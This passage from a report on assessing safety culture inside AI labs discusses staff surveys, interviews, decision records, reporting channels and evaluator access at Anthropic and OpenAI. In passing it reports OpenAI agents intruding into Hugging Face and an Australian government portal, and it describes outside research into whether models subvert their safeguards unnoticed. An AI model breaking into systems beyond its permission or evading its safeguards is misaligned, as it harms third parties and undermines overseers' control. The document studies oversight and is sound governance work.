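| Who approved Anthropic's letter to Congress? | A critic's account, partly conceded | The drafts and approvals |
| Why did OpenAI fire the three researchers? | Disputed claims | The inquiry's findings, and penalties in similar cases |
| Do executives underestimate the danger? | Unnamed sources, against named public statements | Requests for delay, with the answers; survey results by level |
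| Was GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled for safety? | Press report of the company's reasons | Test results and the sales forecast before the decision |

### Why resignations are a biased sample

People who resign in public differ from those who stay and from those who leave quietly. Suppose that 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees think it is reckless. In one year, 20 of them leave, along with 72 of the other 900. If ten of the 20 speak publicly but only two of the 72 do, outsiders will hear from 12 former employees, ten of whom think the lab is reckless. Outsiders might conclude that most of the staff think so too, when only a tenth do.

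The bias can also make a lab's staff look more content than they are, as it would have if exit agreements had silenced all ten. Money also keeps some worried people from leaving. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined shares of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Either amount gives people a strong reason to stay and to hope that the company is right.

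Confidentiality also affects which memories become public. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) warns readers that he chose emotionally intense moments partly because he could share them without breaching the spirit of his agreements. Such accounts therefore contain much more about how people felt than about who decided what, which is what an assessor most needs to know. Meyer's personal blog post *Mission as Management* quotes a statement from the resignation letter of the head of Anthropic's safeguards research that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is a serious statement from a well-placed person, but the quoted passage also doesn't identify a decision that anyone could check.

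Resignations are still useful as leads. An assessor could ask team members who stayed about the same events, and compare the team's turnover with that of similar teams. If safety staff leave at three times the rate of other researchers with similar pay and experience, the difference needs an explanation even if none of those who left speaks publicly.

### Why a lab that discloses more can look worse

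The advice of 27 June is the most damaging fact about OpenAI's response, and OpenAI disclosed it in its own report. Another lab might have had a similar incident and not disclosed it. If readers judge companies more harshly for such admissions, the next company will write a vaguer report.

Outside evaluators feel this pressure too. METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. An independent report may therefore be milder in tone than one by an investigator who doesn't need the company's goodwill.

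Looking at who revealed each incident first is a partial remedy. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Australian officials reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, and the prime minister complained that the company took far too long to tell his government, according to Global News. These cases count against OpenAI in a way that its own admissions do not. A lab that nearly always reports its incidents first is probably more open than one whose victims usually do, even if it has more known incidents. This comparison doesn't work for incidents that harm nobody outside the lab, because outsiders will rarely discover them.

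The cases above come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this doesn't show that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have healthier cultures. The Standard reports that security incidents have involved Google's models too, and Wiblin counts Google DeepMind among three labs that had serious scandals in the autumn of 2026. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta tried to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, which is at least a reason to be cautious about taking silence from its former staff as a good sign. xAI's decision to drop its capability thresholds raises the same question as the change to Anthropic's pause commitment, which is whether the company's safety staff had agreed to it.

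## Assessing safety culture inside an AI lab

An assessor with access to a lab's records could settle many questions that outsiders can only argue about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such access. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. For example, an auditor might show that a lab's public chatbot is well controlled but never examine a riskier research model, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

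The plan treats safety culture as part of governance, along with launch decisions, incident response and the division of responsibilities. Auditors need this evidence partly to judge how far to trust everything else. A safety document means more to someone who knows who wrote it and what incentives they had. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with costs that they call very uncertain:

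| Level | Evidence relevant to culture | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Organisation chart, company statements, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Release checklists, escalation logs and decision records; interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Major decisions as they happen; interviews with any relevant employee; a safety culture assessment across functions | Several million dollars a year |
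| 4, very high | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for staff who disclose hidden computing | Several million dollars a year |

A dedicated culture assessment appears only at level 3, which the paper says might be feasible in early 2027. But level 2 already includes most of the records and interviews that an assessor needs, so a lab could start sooner. The paper has authors from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which could gain work from such audits. That is a reason to question how much auditing the paper recommends, but it doesn't make escalation logs less useful to an assessor.

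### Who commissions it and who holds the data

A chief executive can start an assessment quickly and order staff to cooperate, but much of it will concern the chief executive's own decisions. A board committee has authority over executives but usually depends on them for information. Wasil and colleagues wanted developers to present their evidence to regulators. A regulator may be able to compel answers, but employees may say less if they think they are talking to a prosecutor. A charitable foundation could fund an assessment without having a stake in the result, but it has no right to enter the lab.

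The board is probably the best choice to commission the assessment, as long as the contract protects the assessor from the executives. The contract should fix the fee in advance so that nobody can cut it after a bad interim finding. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and standard terms that stop a lab from shopping around for a lenient auditor. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the lab to pay. BP paid for Baker's panel and still got a critical report, but few assessments attract as much public attention as that one.

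An evaluator's other business with a lab can create a conflict of interest, as can its fee. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with continuing access to a lab's staff, models and records. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Accenture may do honest work, but a harsh report could put its joint business with Anthropic at risk as well as its fee.

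Staff won't be frank if a manager might later search their answers. The assessor should therefore keep the raw survey answers and interview notes and give the lab only grouped results, even though the lab can reasonably say it needs detail to fix problems.

If a company commissions the assessment through its lawyers, it may claim legal privilege and keep the findings secret, which can ruin the assessment. Companies do need confidential legal advice, but the contract should make clear that the assessor can see ordinary safety objections even if somebody copied a lawyer into the email.

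Assessors also shouldn't promise more confidentiality than a court would respect. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court hearing such a case might order a lab or its assessor to hand over survey data, which would not include respondents' names if the assessor had never collected them.

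### What access the labs have granted so far

Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would embed evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one evaluator, METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements for narrower pilot projects.

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The other partnerships are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

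OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length and concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside models during training. Apollo's project has the most detailed published terms. They include limits on its contact with staff, which UA.News describes in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

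| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Authorised employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names |
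| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, plus material withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Apollo's terms would make a culture assessment very difficult. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had told her to stop asking for more tests, and there was no written record, OpenAI would have to confirm the remark before Apollo could report it.

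OpenAI's caution is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and a stray detail can reveal a trade secret. It also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These terms may suit Apollo's project, which studies models rather than managers. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest is a study Transluce hopes to carry out in 2027, which would look at how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

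METR's access at Anthropic is a better model for assessing culture, because it covers practices and the company cannot veto the findings. The terms took some bargaining, as both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and an assessor should get that permission in writing before starting work. Otherwise the lab may grant generous access to its models but have a lawyer attend every interview.

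### The staff survey

A lab can hire an outside firm to survey all of its employees, or an independent group can survey people across several labs. In a survey of one lab, the assessor has a list of employees and can calculate response rates and compare departments. A survey across labs does not need any company's permission and may reach people who distrust their employer's survey, but nobody knows how well the respondents represent the workforce.

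The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs an independent survey, developed with Coventry University, that is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes about ten. The survey asks which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist. AIWI promises a report, but its survey page doesn't include any results.

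AIWI doesn't rank companies, so respondents have less reason to make their employer look good or bad. They can skip any question, including the one asking for their employer's name. This protects them but limits what the results can show about any one lab.

Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI also has to keep out impostors. It includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey. This seems to conflict with its promise of privacy, because the page advertises "no metadata collection" but also says that AIWI monitors metadata on survey completion. Both statements may be true if the data cannot identify anyone, but a frightened employee may notice the apparent contradiction and close the page.

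Surveys from less careful sources can spread quickly. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a claim by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety. But the 82% were people who said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count, so the share who had kept quiet about safety could be anything up to 82%.

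Readers can't use the figure to diagnose any lab's safety culture until they also know how many people answered, how the agency found them, and whether "AI workers" means researchers at frontier labs or anyone whose company sells an AI product.

Labs' own surveys need the same scrutiny. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited a survey on model use. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. The same faults would spoil a survey of safety culture.

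The main survey measure of conflict between safety and commercial teams is the gap between their answers. The assessor subtracts the share of safety staff who answer favourably from the share of product staff who do. If 85% of product staff and 40% of safety staff think a serious concern would delay a launch, the gap is 45 percentage points. Either group may be wrong, so the assessor should use the gap to decide which launches to examine.

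Questions about recent events work better than questions about values because they are harder to answer with a slogan. For example, an assessor could ask "In the past six months, did you decide not to raise a safety concern?" instead of "Do we put safety first?"

#### Small teams and coached answers

Combining a small safety team's survey results with those of other teams protects its members' anonymity but can hide their answers. If four people average 1.5 on a five-point scale and 16 colleagues in other teams average 4.0, the combined average is 3.5, which looks healthy.

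If an outsider interviews the small team instead, its members should approve the wording of any finding before it goes into the report, because they will know better than the assessor which details would identify them. The assessor should paraphrase written comments, especially at an AI lab, where a manager could ask a language model to compare their style with internal messages.

Managers may also coach people before a survey or interview, as Boeing's lawyers reportedly did. They can legitimately remind staff not to reveal customer data, but they should not suggest answers. The assessor can ask to see any briefing material and add a survey question asking whether anyone advised staff how to answer. Giving short notice also leaves less time for coaching. If people from different departments describe a launch in the same polished phrases, the assessor should ask each of them for details that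 a briefing is unlikely to cover, such as what they were doing on the day the tests finished.

### Interviews across levels

The assessor should choose most interviewees at random from a full staff list, then add people with special knowledge, such as the head of testing and anyone who recently left. Random selection matters because a company will naturally suggest articulate employees who like working there. Volunteers are useful but may have unusually strong views.

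The number of interviews matters too. If 10% of employees have felt pressure to drop a safety concern and would say so, a random sample of 20 people has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of including none of them. With 30 people, the chance falls to about 4%. If the problem is confined to one department, an assessor should draw a separate sample there.

Interviews usually work best when the assessor asks everyone about the same launch. An executive, a product manager and a safety researcher can each say when they first heard of a problem, who could have delayed the release and what would have changed the decision. Their accounts will differ for innocent reasons, since people forget dates and see only part of the work. But if the executive remembers a full discussion and the researcher says she never got a reply to her message, the assessor knows to request the message and any records of the discussion.

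Interviewers often spend too much time with the safety team, whose members tend to have the clearest opinions about safety culture. Product engineers can describe how they see a safety request that arrives two days before a deadline, and whether their manager would approve if they accepted it. People who run the computing systems may know of training runs that the safety team has not heard about.

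OpenAI staff may now hesitate to speak to any outsider. According to KJZZ, Balesni says he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it dismissed him and his two colleagues over sensitive information, and that many of its researchers work productively with such organisations. Whichever account is right, a general invitation to "be open" won't reassure an employee who has read both. Staff need written rules on what they may share, like Anthropic's, and a promise that managers will not ask what they said.

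### Reviewing past decisions

Records of past decisions show what the lab did when safety and speed conflicted. An assessor can review a random sample or concentrate on the worst incidents. The worst incidents reveal more per hour of work, but an assessor who reviews only those makes the accident investigator's mistake of never looking at decisions that turned out well. It is better to do both and report the results separately.

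The list of decisions should come from the lab's computing and release systems, because managers may leave out launches they regret. It should include internal models, cancelled projects and changes to products already in use. For each decision, the assessor looks for objections in test reports, document comments and chat messages, as well as the official minutes.

Five measures describe the conflict between safety and commercial teams:

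| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between functions | Favourable share among product staff minus the share among safety staff | The two groups may know about different launches |
| Objections upheld | Recorded safety objections that changed a launch, divided by all recorded safety objections | It omits concerns that nobody recorded |
| Testing time | Days allowed for testing the final version, divided by days the testers first requested | Testers learn to request only what they expect to get |
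| Power to stop a release | Who can stop one alone, who can overrule them, and how often each has happened | Nobody may dare to use the power |
| Later careers | Objectors' pay, promotions and departures after two years, compared with similar colleagues | The numbers are usually tiny |

An objection has changed a launch if it led to a delay, a new safeguard, a narrower release or a cancellation. The assessor should settle this definition before reading the files, because a company will be tempted to count a reworded sentence in the documentation as a change.

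Suppose the assessor finds ten recorded objections, of which managers upheld four. The rate is 40%, but ten cases are too few to estimate precisely how often managers uphold objections. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If the underlying rate were 12%, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or more being upheld, and if it were 74%, a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. With 40 upheld out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 50%.

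These calculations assume that each objection is a separate case. If six of the ten concerned the same launch, the uncertainty would be greater. Comparisons between years are also weak. If nothing had changed, a difference at least as large as the one between four in ten and seven in ten would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

Even a precise acceptance rate could be a good or a bad sign. A low rate may mean that managers ignore safety staff, or that staff feel free to raise doubtful cases and managers reject them for sound reasons. Managers who listen may produce a high rate, but so may staff who raise only the objections they are sure to win. Managers could also reach a rate of 60% by accepting six easy requests and rejecting the four that would have delayed the launch.

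A panel of outside experts can review each objection using the information available at the time, without learning what managers decided or what happened afterwards, and say what it would have done. If the panel would have upheld eight of ten objections and managers upheld four, the files on which they disagree deserve a closer look. The panel should also see the product team's reasons for going ahead, because it may be overcautious when a delay doesn't affect its members.

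Assessors should also measure testing time as the share of requested days that testers get with the final version of the model. Suppose testers ask for 20 days and get eight, but the developers change the model on day six. The testers had only two days with the final version, or 10% of what they requested. After a few launches like that, they may ask for only two days because they know they won't get more, and the share will rise to 100% without any extra testing. Assessors should therefore also check how many planned tests the team finished before the launch.

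Even a lab's formal rules may not make clear who can stop a release. At OpenAI, an advisory group, the executives and the board all have a role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, says the company's non-profit parent also kept total control over safety and security decisions. With so many bodies involved, each may expect another to act. An assessor can test this by telling senior staff that a dangerous fault has appeared two hours before an imaginary launch, then recording whom they call and how long they take to reach someone who can stop the launch.

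### Checking the reporting channels

An assessor can trace real reports through the lab's reporting system or submit a test report. Real reports show how the lab treats people who have something to lose. A test report, which the board would have to approve in advance, shows how quickly somebody replies and whether the report reaches the executive it criticises. But staff who learn that some reports are fake may take the next real one less seriously. Assessors should therefore trace real reports first, and submit a test only where a lab has too few real ones to study.

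For each report, the assessor records when it arrived, when somebody answered, who investigated and what changed. The investigator should not work for the person named in the report. The assessor should also ask a random group of employees where they would take a concern about their own department head. If half of them don't know, the reporting channel isn't working, however good the written policy is.

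The assessor then checks what happened to the people who objected, including those who did so in a chat message or a meeting rather than through the official channel. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's statement that "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." The assessor could test such a claim by using personnel records to list everyone who made a serious objection in a given year and match each of them to colleagues with a similar job, seniority and earlier performance ratings.

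Comparing departure rates rarely proves anything on its own when there are few objectors. If 15% of similar colleagues leave within two years, there is still about a 16% chance that two or more of five objectors will leave by coincidence. The individual files may be more informative. A poor performance review supports the company if it came before the objection, but needs explaining if it came a month afterwards, following years of praise. Lost influence counts too, since a researcher can keep her salary and title but stop being invited to launch meetings.

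### Publishing the results

Publishing the full report lets outsiders check the reasoning, but it can expose employees and reveal weaknesses to attackers. People may speak more frankly if the report is confidential, but a confidential report is easy to ignore. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. The public version should at least include the questions, response rates, methods, main findings and everything the lab refused to show.

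The lab should be able to correct factual errors before publication, but not negotiate the conclusions. The assessor could list each correction it accepted and whether that correction changed a finding. A common failure is for the lab to publish a favourable sentence from the report and withhold the rest, so the contract should require it to release the whole summary or nothing.

The report also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues treat culture as one of the slower-moving things auditors check, suitable for periodic deep assessment. But a lab can dissolve a safety team quickly, so a new chief executive, a large reorganisation or a serious incident should prompt at least a partial reassessment.

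The report should also claim no more than interviews and decision records can support. Wasil and colleagues gave 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for the risk of an AI-enabled biological attack. This kind of evidence cannot show that a lab meets such a limit, but it can show that the lab skipped its own tests, which would be a good reason to doubt any calculation based on those tests.

Once a lab publishes a measure, managers may try to improve the number instead of the conduct behind it. For example, a department that upheld four of ten serious objections last year could do the same this year, but also encourage staff to file ten trivial objections and uphold them all. The share of objections upheld would rise from 40% to 70%, although managers handled serious objections no better than before. Tying bonuses to this rate would make such manipulation more likely.

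Publishing the measures would be better than keeping them secret, because outsiders could then check the lab's progress. The lab should keep the measures out of pay formulas, and the assessor should choose which launches to examine only after the launches have happened. Some questions should stay the same each year so that results are comparable, while others should change without warning. The assessor should also read a few of the upheld objections each year, since a batch of trivial ones is easy to recognise.
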